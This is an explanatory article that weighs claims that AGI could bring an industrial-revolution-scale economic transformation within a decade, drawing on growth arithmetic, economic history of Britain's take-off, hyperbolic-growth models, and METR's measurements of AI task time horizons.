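# Transformative AI Timelines and the Claim That AGI Could Bring an Industrial Revolution in Under a Decade

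## What does the claim say?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do essentially all the cognitive work people can. The heads of several AI companies, and some well-known forecasters outside them, expect it within a few years. They also expect it to change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and in about a decade rather than a century or so. The date of AGI and the size of its effect are separate predictions, and plenty of people accept one without the other.

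### Who says it

The most quoted wording comes from Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind. He told The Guardian in August 2025 that the change would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster", as Crouse (2025) reported in *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'*. He then expected AGI in five to ten years, according to PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims*. He made the same comparison at Stanford, in a conversation McDowell (2026) published in June, and said people would look back on the present as "the foothills of the singularity". The singularity is a hypothetical point after which AI progress becomes too fast to foresee.

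On the 20VC podcast, also in 2026, Hassabis no longer said "maybe". He said the change would be "unfolding over a decade instead of a century" and that there was a "very good chance" of AGI within five years. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions* also records his qualifications. He said AGI still needs several major advances, including continual learning and long-term planning, and he thinks AI is somewhat overhyped for the coming year but underrated over the next ten.

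*AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, opens with a similar prediction, that the impact of superhuman AI over the next decade will exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. Neither that sentence nor Hassabis's slogan gives a unit of measurement.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said in The New York Times in February 2026 that AI could push growth to something like 10 to 15% a year. A day later, in the interview Patel published as *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, he gave a slightly wider range of 10 to 20% and ruled out 300%. He traced the range to his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). The economists Moll and Imas (2026) collect the 10 to 15% figure, along with several more extreme ones, in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*

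Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, went further in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wrote that growth could reach "30%/year and beyond, quite possibly multiple doublings a year". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, has since advised people to plan for doublings of the economy in the 2030s, which Moll and Imas read as growth of 100% a year. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a lecture on AI progress at the International Monetary Fund's annual meeting in October 2026. He introduced the text of the lecture in *Import AI 477* (2026) by writing that "we're in the early stages of the singularity".

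Most of these people build AI for a living, so they see early what the systems can do, but they know much less about how fast a hospital or a cement plant will change. Their growth forecasts also vary widely, and 10% growth would produce a very different world from 100% growth.

### What the words mean

People who make the claim disagree about whether AGI must be able to do physical work. This matters a lot for growth, because an economy also has to build and move things. Aschenbrenner describes "drop-in remote workers", who need no body, and adds robots later. Amodei describes a "country of geniuses in a data center" and would "tack on another year or two" for robotics. The AI 2027 scenario is about superhuman AI, which is closer to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called superintelligence, an intellect far better than people in nearly every domain.

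Dates also get rounded. *AI 2027* says in its introduction that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all predicted AGI within five years, but four months later Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicted five to ten years.

A timeline is a forecast of when some stated level of AI will exist. It is better expressed as a probability distribution than as a single year, because a distribution shows how much probability the forecaster gives to later dates. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year at publication, but that their medians, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not, were somewhat later. A forecast's median can fall after its most likely year when the forecast has a long tail of late dates. Amodei's 90% probability that his "country of geniuses" will exist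 within ten years is one point on a probability distribution.

"Transformative AI" shifts attention from what a system can do to what it causes. Holden Karnofsky introduced the term at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation since renamed Coefficient Giving. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about "a transition comparable to (or more significant than) the agricultural or industrial revolution". Since that leaves much to judgment, he added a more detailed definition, which an AI system can meet in any of these ways:

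- It could do everything human scientists do, unaided, in developing a technology that goes on to drive such a transition.
- It could perform the tasks that in 2016 made up most full-time jobs, or more than half of world wages, at about the cost of employing people.
- It is itself the main driver of such a transition, as surveillance or autonomous weapons might be.

A system could meet this definition while falling well short of AGI. One of Karnofsky's examples is AI that speeds up technology as much as the Industrial Revolution did by reading the scientific literature, generating hypotheses and designing experiments. An AGI that nobody put to work would pass the wage test, which depends only on a system's capabilities, but would not meet the rough definition, because that depends on the system's actual effects.

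People have since used the term both more loosely and more strictly. Open Philanthropy found that most people who met the definition took it to mean a much smaller change, perhaps because they had heard so much about a "fourth industrial revolution". Tom Davidson writes in Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that his colleague Ajeya Cotra used a stricter definition: AI that makes gross world product grow by 20 to 30% a year, roughly ten times its present rate. Gross world product is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world produces in a year.

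Explosive growth is the most precisely defined of these terms, though definitions vary. Davidson sets the threshold at 30% a year. His plain-language account for Coefficient Giving notes that world output now doubles every 20 to 30 years and would then double every two or three. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) requires gross world product to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a crash doesn't count. A single year can meet that definition, whereas one side in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate published in Asterisk, requires at least ten times the past century's growth rate, sustained for a decade. Amodei's 10 to 20% doesn't meet any of these definitions.

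### The arithmetic of growth

Output that grows at an annual rate *g* doubles in ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *g*) years. Small differences in the rate compound into large differences in output over time.

| Growth a year | Years to double | Size after ten years (start = 1) | Where the rate comes up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 | Roughly the recent US rate |
| 4.7% | 15 | 1.6 | Twice as rich in 15 years |
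| 6.6% | 10.8 | 1.9 | Britain's rise of 1850–1913, in ten years |
| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 | Amodei's lower figure |
| 15% | 5 | 4.0 | Amodei's upper figure in The New York Times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 | Explosive growth; Aschenbrenner |
| 100% | 1 | 1,024 | Douglas's doublings |

Moll and Imas recommend deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then computing the annual growth rate that implies. Becoming twice as rich takes only 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, people would be ten times as rich after 15 years and a hundred times as rich after 30. If faster growth starts late, the later rate must be higher to reach the same level. For example, if growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling by year 15 takes about 6.1% in each of the remaining ten.

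The same method gives a figure for "an industrial revolution in a decade". British income per head grew by about 1.02% a year from 1850 to 1913, a 1.9-fold rise over 63 years. Achieving that rise in ten years would require growth of about 6.6% a year. Fitting a full century of growth at the British rate into ten years would require 10.7% a year. Both rates would be extraordinary for a rich country, but they are far below 30%. So a person can consistently believe in an industrial revolution in a decade and think explosive growth is absurd.

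Hassabis's "ten times bigger" may not refer to income at all, and if it does, it can be read in more than one way. Multiplying the British gain of 90% by ten would make people about ten times as rich, which requires income growth of about 26% a year over a decade. Multiplying the number of doublings by ten would make them about 600 times as rich, which requires roughly 90% a year.

So the same slogans can refer to several different claims. The mildest is that a change about as large as the Industrial Revolution will happen in a tenth of the time, for which growth somewhere between 6 and 11% would be enough. A stronger claim is that the change will be far larger, as Aschenbrenner and Douglas expect, which implies growth of about 25% or more.

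In another version of the claim, technology transforms daily life quickly but has little effect on measured GDP. *The forthcoming rate of economic growth?* (2022), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, doubts a forecast of US growth above 20% and gives a precedent for this version. Electricity, consumer goods and fast travel remade the world in the fifty years after 1870, yet the blog's author knew of no extreme GDP or productivity figures from those years. This version is the hardest to test because slow growth would not refute it. Someone who predicted 30% growth should not be allowed to switch to it afterwards.

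Economists also distinguish level effects from growth effects. A level effect makes the economy larger once, after which growth returns to its old rate, while a growth effect raises the rate permanently. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports an illustrative calculation by Charles Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, assumed to make up half of the economy's inputs, and GDP rises by 19%. This is a level effect that, spread over ten years, adds about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth during that period only.

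If an economy's growth rate rose permanently from 2% to 4%, after ten years the economy would be 21% larger than it would otherwise have been, almost the same as in Jones's case. After fifty years it would be more than two and a half times as large, while the economy with the one-off gain would still be only 19% ahead. It would therefore be hard to tell from a decade of good GDP figures whether AI had raised growth permanently or produced a one-off gain.

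A level effect can still be large, and a large enough one would satisfy a claim about a single decade. Aschenbrenner argues that if automation multiplied AI research effort a million-fold, the one-time gain could be huge even if the resulting progress did not keep speeding up research. He compares this to a country that raises science spending from 1% to 20% of GDP. Its growth would be much faster for decades before diminishing returns brought it back to its old rate.

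### Three links

The claim rests on an argument with three steps. First, AI soon becomes able to do most cognitive work. Second, that AI speeds up research, beginning with research on AI itself. Third, the results reach production fast enough to change the economy within about ten years.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes automated researchers improving AI software until it can handle the cognitive work it can't yet do. They then work out how to control robots, which he regards as mainly a software problem, and factories go from using human workers directed by AI to using only robots. Meanwhile, a billion artificial scientists and engineers do a century's worth of research in years, and robot factories build more robot factories. He allows for robots causing a few years' delay. He also expects regulation and public resistance to hold down overall GDP, for instance by keeping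 human doctors and lawyers in their jobs. Growth would be fastest, he thinks, where competition removes such barriers, as it might in military production. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse 2025), which has a chapter called "A century in a decade", also treats an intelligence explosion, a technology explosion and an industrial explosion as separate events.

The links should be kept separate because their probabilities multiply. Someone who gives each of the three links a 70% chance, assuming the one before it holds, should give the whole chain about 34%. The links also differ in how much they would affect growth. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the economic theory, find that fully automating production would raise growth dramatically by itself, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would hasten the transformation but might not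 bring it about alone. On that account, growth could stay in single digits despite very fast scientific discovery if production still depended on people.

People dispute different steps in the argument. Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but call growth above 10% in the next 10 to 15 years extremely unlikely. Jones also expects fast AI progress with modest growth for a decade or two. Some caution about production comes from Hassabis's own company. In *How and when does AGI transform the economy?*, an essay from Google DeepMind's institute, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue that economic transformation depends on thresholds in how well AI agents coordinate, not on their individual skill alone. Legg co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis.

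*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* found the same split in a survey of academic economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the general public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but US growth of just 2.5% a year.

In Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, Erdil and Besiroglu find the economic case for explosive growth strong if AI can replace human labour across the board, but they put the odds of seeing such growth by 2100 at about even. Their support for the growth mechanism therefore doesn't imply a short timeline.

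Amodei accepts all three links but sees a limit on how fast the last can happen. He describes two fast curves, one for what the models can do and a later one for their spread through the economy. He expects that spread to be much quicker than for any earlier technology, "but not infinitely fast". Large companies adopt a new tool months after start-ups do because their lawyers and security teams have to approve it first.

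His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that this explains much. Firms hire people all the time, at great expense and with no guarantee of quality, while an AI worker could read a company's entire message history in minutes and a firm could copy one it had already vetted. Patel argued that if AI really matched a good employee, it should be easier to bring in than a new recruit, so slow uptake suggests that the models still lack something. If Amodei is right, slow adoption today is a lag that will mostly clear within a few years, but if Patel is right, it is evidence against the first link, and AGI is further off than the models' test scores suggest.

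## Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent?

People use the Industrial Revolution both to gauge how much AI could change the economy and as evidence that such a change is possible. The comparison is now so common that the White House's *The Revolution of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a chapter of the Economic Report of the President, begins with it. Many who hear that growth might pass 20% a year object that nothing like it has ever happened. The usual reply is that a sceptic in the 1700s could have said the same about the growth that was coming, and would have been wrong. The strength of that reply depends on how much growth actually changed, and economic historians have changed their minds about that.

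### How fast the take-off was

From 1252 to 1652, real income per head in Britain grew by about 0.07% a year, according to figures the economist Matt Clancy (2026) uses in *Is the Industrial Revolution a good precedent for explosive economic growth today?* At that rate, income takes almost a thousand years to double. Growth then rose gradually over about two centuries, reaching 1.02% a year by 1850, about fifteen times the earlier rate.

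Historians used to think the Industrial Revolution was faster. In 1982 C. Knick Harley published a new index of British industrial production, which grew about a third more slowly between 1760 and 1830 than the standard estimates. Nicholas Crafts also lowered the growth estimates for the period. The estimates of Britain's later income stayed roughly the same, so slower growth meant that the country was already fairly rich by the middle of the eighteenth century and that much of its growth had come earlier. Crafts and Harley's joint figures, from 1992, put growth in income per head at just 0.48% a year between 1700 and 1870. In *Editor's Introduction*, Mokyr describes a growing consensus, "though not universally shared", that early industrial growth was slow, and notes that some historians wanted to drop the term "Industrial Revolution" altogether.

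The economic historian Gregory Clark is among those who still see an abrupt break. In *The Industrial Revolution*, he writes that the growth of economic efficiency in England rose from close to zero to close to 1% a year, seemingly within fifty years of 1800.

These disagreements persist because the early records are thin. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) use wages and population in *When Did Growth Begin?*, which they consider among the best-measured series for the period. Plague halved England's population between 1300 and 1450, and wages rose because workers were scarce. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly at their 1300 levels. If productivity had improved in the meantime, the same number of people would have earned more. After 1630, wages and population began to rise together, which requires higher productivity.

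From these movements, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined) did not grow before 1600, then grew about 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800 and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860. They estimate that it was 95% higher in 1850 than in 1500. Gregory Clark's series, built from wages, rents and other input prices, shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Robert Allen's estimate, for farming only, shows a rise of 162%.

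By most of these figures, Britain's Industrial Revolution is a precedent for a large change in the growth rate, but a poor one for a fast change. Nobody alive in 1800 had seen a transformation within a decade, and many other countries did not start growing quickly until much later.

### Growth that speeds itself up

A more ambitious argument is that the Industrial Revolution was part of an acceleration in total world output that began with the first farmers. The British figures above, by contrast, are for income per head. Before 1800 most people lived barely above subsistence, so total output grew mainly because the population did.

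The economist Michael Kremer gave the idea its best-known form in 1993, adapting a model by the demographer Ronald Lee. More people have more ideas, and one person's idea can benefit everybody. Better techniques produce more food, which supports more people, who have still more ideas. In this model, the growth rate rises as the economy gets larger.

Mathematicians call this hyperbolic growth, and it behaves quite differently from exponential growth, in which the percentage rate stays fixed. Take an economy of size 1 that grows at 1% a year, and let the rate always be proportional to the size:

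| Size | Growth rate | Years to the next doubling | Year reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 50 | 0 |
| 2 | 2% | 25 | 50 |
| 4 | 4% | 12.5 | 75 |
| 8 | 8% | 6.25 | 87.5 |
| 16 | 16% | 3.1 | 93.75 |

Each doubling of the economy takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into a hundred years, and the economy's size becomes infinite in year 100. At a constant growth rate of 1%, it would have grown only 2.7-fold by then.

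The time world output took to double grew shorter until 1975, but has not become shorter since. The blog post *Hyperbolic growth* lists the doublings since the year 0, using estimates by the economic historian Brad DeLong. The first took 1,000 years and the next about 600, followed by 200, 100 and 40. The doubling that ended in 1975 took 15 years, and the one after it took 20.

In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 2,000 years of population figures. The curve reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, a date they evidently chose as a joke. World population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

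David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, made the most careful attempt to do the same for output. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts from the equation

growth rate = *s* × *y*^*B*,

where *y* is gross world product and *s* is a constant. If *B* is 0, growth is exponential; in the table above, *B* is 1. Roodman added random shocks, so that a plague or a lucky invention could shift everything after it, and fitted the result to estimates running from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He found a *B* of 0.55, which means that each doubling should take about 68% as long as the last. World output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If every later doubling shortened by that ratio, the series would run out around 2060.

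The full model puts the median date of infinity earlier, at 2047, give or take 16 years, with practically no chance of avoiding it. *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman's (2020) plain-language account, also shows how much the model's outcomes depend on luck. He simulated alternative histories starting from 10,000 BCE. In one, the economy exploded by 3000 BCE, while in others it still had not done so by 5000 CE.

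Roodman acknowledges that infinite output is impossible. He takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. It could speed up enormously, most likely because of AI, or it could collapse if growth destroyed something it depends on.

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, reached a different conclusion from similar data. His paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) divides two million years of world product into hunting, farming and industrial eras, each with a roughly constant growth rate. In each era the economy grew a few hundredfold, at about a hundred times the rate of the era before. Hanson calculated that if a fourth era followed the same pattern, it might begin within a century and the economy might double in days, though he called the evidence for this weak.

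### Why the acceleration stopped

Kremer's loop only works if extra output leads to extra people, as it did for most of history. But as countries grew richer, people began to have fewer children, a change known as the demographic transition. Output kept rising, but it no longer made the population grow faster, so economic growth stopped speeding up as the economy got larger.

Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy offers an explanation for why economic growth accelerated for so long and then held steady for 150 years. For most of the past 10,000 years, labour, capital and technology were all "accumulable", meaning that more output led to more of each. This is no longer true of labour. AI could make it true again, because if machines could do people's work, more output would mean more machines to do it. Economists have modelled this possibility formally.

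Roodman concludes, however, that theory explains accelerating growth more easily than constant growth. In the standard models, growth is steady only because economists assume that something, usually technology or population, grows at a fixed rate. The economist Charles Jones has proposed that population growth is the most plausible source of steady economic growth. If he is right, growth in income per head should slow when population growth does. Roodman points out that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per head kept growing at a remarkably even pace, averaging 1.7% a year.

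Nobody can say with confidence what keeps recent growth steady, so we have less reason than it seems to expect the steadiness to last, though that doesn't mean the hyperbolic curve is right.

### Was there ever a curve?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Ben Garfinkel (2020) reports that Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC seem to come from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. He examined other sources, including recent archaeological data that he believed economists had not yet analysed. Most of them showed no clear acceleration before modern times, and the best-grounded ones provided slight evidence against it. He also found that Kremer's model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if one estimates a key parameter from more recent data.

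Researchers generally agree that growth rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution. Garfinkel argues that a one-off change fits the evidence at least as well as an acceleration going back to the first farmers. If the change was a one-off, there is no long-standing trend for AI to resume.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a reply to Garfinkel's post, provisionally accepted the complaint about the data. Growth seems to have been faster between AD 1 and 1500 than in the ten thousand years before, but that could be the result of misestimating the population in AD 1 by a factor of 1.5, and the real error might well be larger. Christiano still preferred continuous acceleration because the growth rate rose more or less continuously after 1500, when the records are best. A series of constant-rate eras fits that period very badly, even though it has more adjustable parameters. He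 also thought that discarding the figures for AD 1 to 1500 weakens the case for both sides, since growth in that period had been one of the two main pieces of evidence against continuous acceleration, along with the slowdown of recent decades.

He also suggested how a smooth process could look like a jump. A small part of the economy grows much faster than the rest, but this isn't noticeable in the totals until that part has become large. If an automated sector doubled every year or two, it would add about five percentage points to overall growth by the time it made up a tenth of the economy, and about ten points a year or two later.

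In his comment on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman argued that one can fit almost any curve to the data by calling whatever is left over "error", and said this was why he had modelled the randomness. But he also admitted that with data this bad, it was not obvious that "fancy math" gave more insight than verbal debate.

Roodman's own tests give Garfinkel some support. When Roodman fitted his model only to the years up to 1700 and projected it to 1820, actual output came out at the 95th percentile of the simulations. The same exercise for 1870 and 1913 also put actual output above the 90th percentile, and since 1990 growth has been slower than the model predicts. One would expect a curve to be too low for the nineteenth century and too high for the present if it fitted a smooth acceleration to a single step up in growth. However, *Was the industrial revolution a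 drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, reports a very crude check that puts the Revolution almost exactly on trend when one plots doubling times against the size of the economy. AI Impacts states that it has no considered view on the matter.

Holden Karnofsky thinks this dispute matters less than it seems. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, he argues that if history consists of separate growth modes, the economy may enter another one, and that Hanson's extrapolation of the modes is about as dramatic as Roodman's curve. He grants that there is no strong reason to expect the modes to follow any pattern, and that his case would be somewhat weaker without continuous acceleration. He does not dwell on it, but I think that if his argument holds whether growth was smooth or jumpy, the history of growth gives it little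 support.

### How big a jump was it?

Setting the ancient data aside, Clancy thinks the retort about the sceptic of the 1700s is overstated, because growth at ten times the usual rate was much less strange then than it would be now. Average growth was 0.07% a year, so ten times the average was only 0.7%. Incomes varied enough from year to year that people at the start of the Revolution had lived through plenty of years with growth that high. Ten times a modern average of 2% is 20%, and years like that are rare today.

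Clancy then compares the rise in growth during the Industrial Revolution with the normal variation in growth at the time. He measures that variation by the standard deviation, which describes how far growth in a typical year is from its average. For example, if the standard deviation were five percentage points in the old economy, a permanent rise of one point would be a fifth of a standard deviation. In a calmer economy with a standard deviation of two points, the same fifth would be only 0.4 points. Using the actual data, Clancy finds that a jump like the Industrial Revolution would today raise growth in the leading economies to about 2.8% a year.

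An economy growing at 2.8% a year doubles in 25 years, compared with 35 years at 2%. After a decade it is about 8% larger than it would otherwise have been. People would welcome that, but even the mildest reading of "an industrial revolution in a decade" requires growth of more than 6% a year.

Clancy's comparison is a good answer to anyone who treats a tenfold rise as something that happens every few centuries, but it is weaker as a forecast. Around 1650, a good year was usually followed by a worse one, and nobody had seen growth of 1% a year last for generations. Much of the variation in a farming economy comes from harvests and cancels out over time, so the change to sustained growth probably looks bigger against the variation between decades than against the variation between years. There is also no obvious reason why the effect of a new technology should depend on how much growth varied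 before it arrived.

### Escaping from land

If the size of the jump is a poor guide, its cause might be a better one. Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of the faster growth in output during the Revolution to the falling importance of land, and correspondingly less to faster productivity growth. Their simplest model of the old economy is

*Y* = *A* × *Z*^α × *L*^(1−α),

where *Y* is output, *A* productivity, *Z* land and *L* labour. The exponent α measures how much production depends on land, of which there is a fixed amount. If α were one half, doubling the number of workers would raise output by only 41%, and output per worker would fall by 29%. If α were 0.1, output per worker would fall by less than 7%.

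Steam power made production less dependent on land, because coal supplied energy that had previously required land. The evidence is that rents rose only modestly after 1760, even though Britain's labour and capital grew very rapidly, which should have made land scarce and very expensive. When the three economists assume instead that the importance of land stayed constant, they estimate a much larger break in productivity around 1810.

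The essay *Explosive growth from substitution* compares AI to steam power. It argues that towns and early industry grew from 1600 to 1800, but a shortage of land limited them. Steam then let producers do without much of the land they had needed, and wages grew more in sixty years than in the previous two hundred. The invention of farming, by contrast, had raised productivity enormously but left people as dependent on land as before. Labour now limits growth, and AI might let producers do without it.

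The parallel would hold only if AI services became most of the economy and the whole chain that supplies them, from chip factories to power stations, needed very little human work. If AI did the office work while people still built the data centres, labour would continue to limit growth.

So far the evidence is thin. *Explosive growth from substitution* acknowledges that labour's share of income has not fallen much in the 2020s, and its author knows of no serious estimate of how much labour the AI supply chain uses. People also do a far wider range of things than farmland did, which should make them harder to replace. Britain took generations to escape its dependence on land, and this raised growth in income per head to about 1% a year. Getting from there to 30% requires a further argument, which can't be drawn from British history, about what happens when machines can make more machines.

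### What one case can show

The Industrial Revolution shows that a growth rate can hold for centuries and then change permanently, so steady recent growth alone doesn't rule out faster growth. In *Macrohistory in Six Facts*, a November 2026 essay, Halperin notes that American income per head has grown by about 2% a year for 150 years, and that running water, cars and computers all continued that trend. He leaves readers to decide whether to expect the same steady growth or another acceleration like those earlier in history.

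We can learn much less from a single case about how large the next change would be, because the estimate depends on how we measure the last one. British growth rose about fifteenfold, and fifteen times today's 2% is 30%, which is explosive growth. Measured in percentage points, the same increase was 0.95, and adding that to 2% gives just under 3%, close to Clancy's figure.

The timing of another great acceleration is just as hard to infer, because two earlier ones are too few to show whether to count in years or in economic growth. There have been two in about 12,000 years, the invention of farming and the Industrial Revolution, which would give any particular decade roughly one chance in 600 of containing the start of another. Hanson's eras suggest counting in growth instead. Each era multiplied world output a few hundredfold, and in Roodman's series output rose about a hundredfold between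 1820 and 2019, so on that measure the next change could be due within about half a century.

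## How fast are AI abilities growing?

We can't use history to predict when growth will next accelerate, so people who expect AGI soon point to how quickly AI systems have been improving. That speed is hard to express as a single number. Most benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, start out too hard for any model and become too easy within a year or two, and scores on different benchmarks can't be compared. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, avoids these problems by measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time.

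### Measuring ability in hours

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes a minute, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Rewriting a program that tests trading strategies so that it runs 30 times faster takes eight hours, and the longest tasks take about 30 hours. Software scores every task.

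To time the longer tasks, METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average, gave them the same working environment as the AI models, and offered bonuses for finishing quickly. METR's own staff timed the very short tasks. People made over 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt doesn't dominate. The researchers had to estimate the length of 21 tasks.

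Each model then tried each task about eight times, using software that let it run commands and react to the results. Every attempt counted as either a success or a failure. To turn these results into a horizon, the researchers fitted a curve for each model's chance of success:

*p* = σ(*β* × (log *h* − log *t*)).

Here *t* is the task's length, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. The researchers choose *h* and *β* to best fit the model's results. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and *p* is 50%, so *h* is the time horizon. *β* controls how quickly *p* falls as tasks get longer.

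Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest model in the study, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. If the logarithms are natural, those two points imply a *β* of about 1, so the odds of success equal the horizon *h* divided by the task length *t*. On four-hour tasks, about four times its horizon, the model would therefore succeed about one time in five.

Finally, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. For models released from 2019 to early 2025, they found that the horizon doubled about every seven months (212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days). The 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long but doubled at nearly the same rate.

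A one-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and models usually finish them several times faster. A model's chance of success also varies among one-hour tasks, so it isn't 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

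### Doublings in under four months

The original paper noted that progress might have sped up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling time since 2019 was 196 days with both the old and new tasks. (The original estimate of 212 days covered fewer models.) The new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time from 165 days to 131 for models released since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for those released since 2024. Part of this change reflects the choice of tasks, because the new suite lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

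| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The figure in the last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted that the best model at the end of 2026 would have a horizon of about 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The long-run trend implied a little under 20 hours, but she raised her estimate in case the recent, faster trend was real.

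Seven weeks later she withdrew the forecast. Opus 4.6 was already halfway to her median, and it had solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours. She now guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, though it might no longer be measurable by then.

METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out on 20 November with new evaluations of public models. It added tasks that should take people far longer than those in the old suite. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That doubling time, about 110 days, falls between the two recent trends in the January version,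 so the update doesn't clearly show a slowdown or a further acceleration.

A 40-hour working week is at the top of Cotra's January range but well below her March guess. If Opus 4.6 really had a time horizon of 12 hours in February, doubling every 3.6 months would bring the best models to about 80 hours by December. So her January forecast was too low, and her March guess may turn out somewhat too high.

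A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year, while a 3.6-month one multiplies it by ten. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* also finds a speed-up on several other measures, beginning around the release in 2024 of the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering.

### How solid is the trend?

The tests are running out of hard tasks. Once models solve nearly every task in a benchmark, it can no longer distinguish a good model from a much better one. This is called saturation, and it is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

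The lengths of the long tasks are also uncertain. As of January, people had timed only 5 of the 31 longest, and METR had estimated the rest. Faisal reports that most of the human times in the November suite are estimates. Even for a model well within the measurable range, the measured horizon changes each time the suite does. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes on the original tasks and 121 minutes on version 1.1, while *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the conference version of METR's paper, gives 110 minutes.

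Errors in the human task times affect METR's estimates of AI time horizons much more than its estimate of how fast they are growing. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis in November, allowing for these errors, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons themselves by 28 to 47%. If the people METR timed were systematically slow or fast by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3.

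The two results are consistent because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount shifts the whole line up or down without changing its slope. A factor of 2.3 is about 1.2 doublings, so at the current pace it would move any predicted date by only about four months. An error that grows with task length would change the slope. METR may have used more skilled people to time its harder tasks, though ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data. If so, the recorded times for long tasks would be too short, and progress would be faster than the chart shows.

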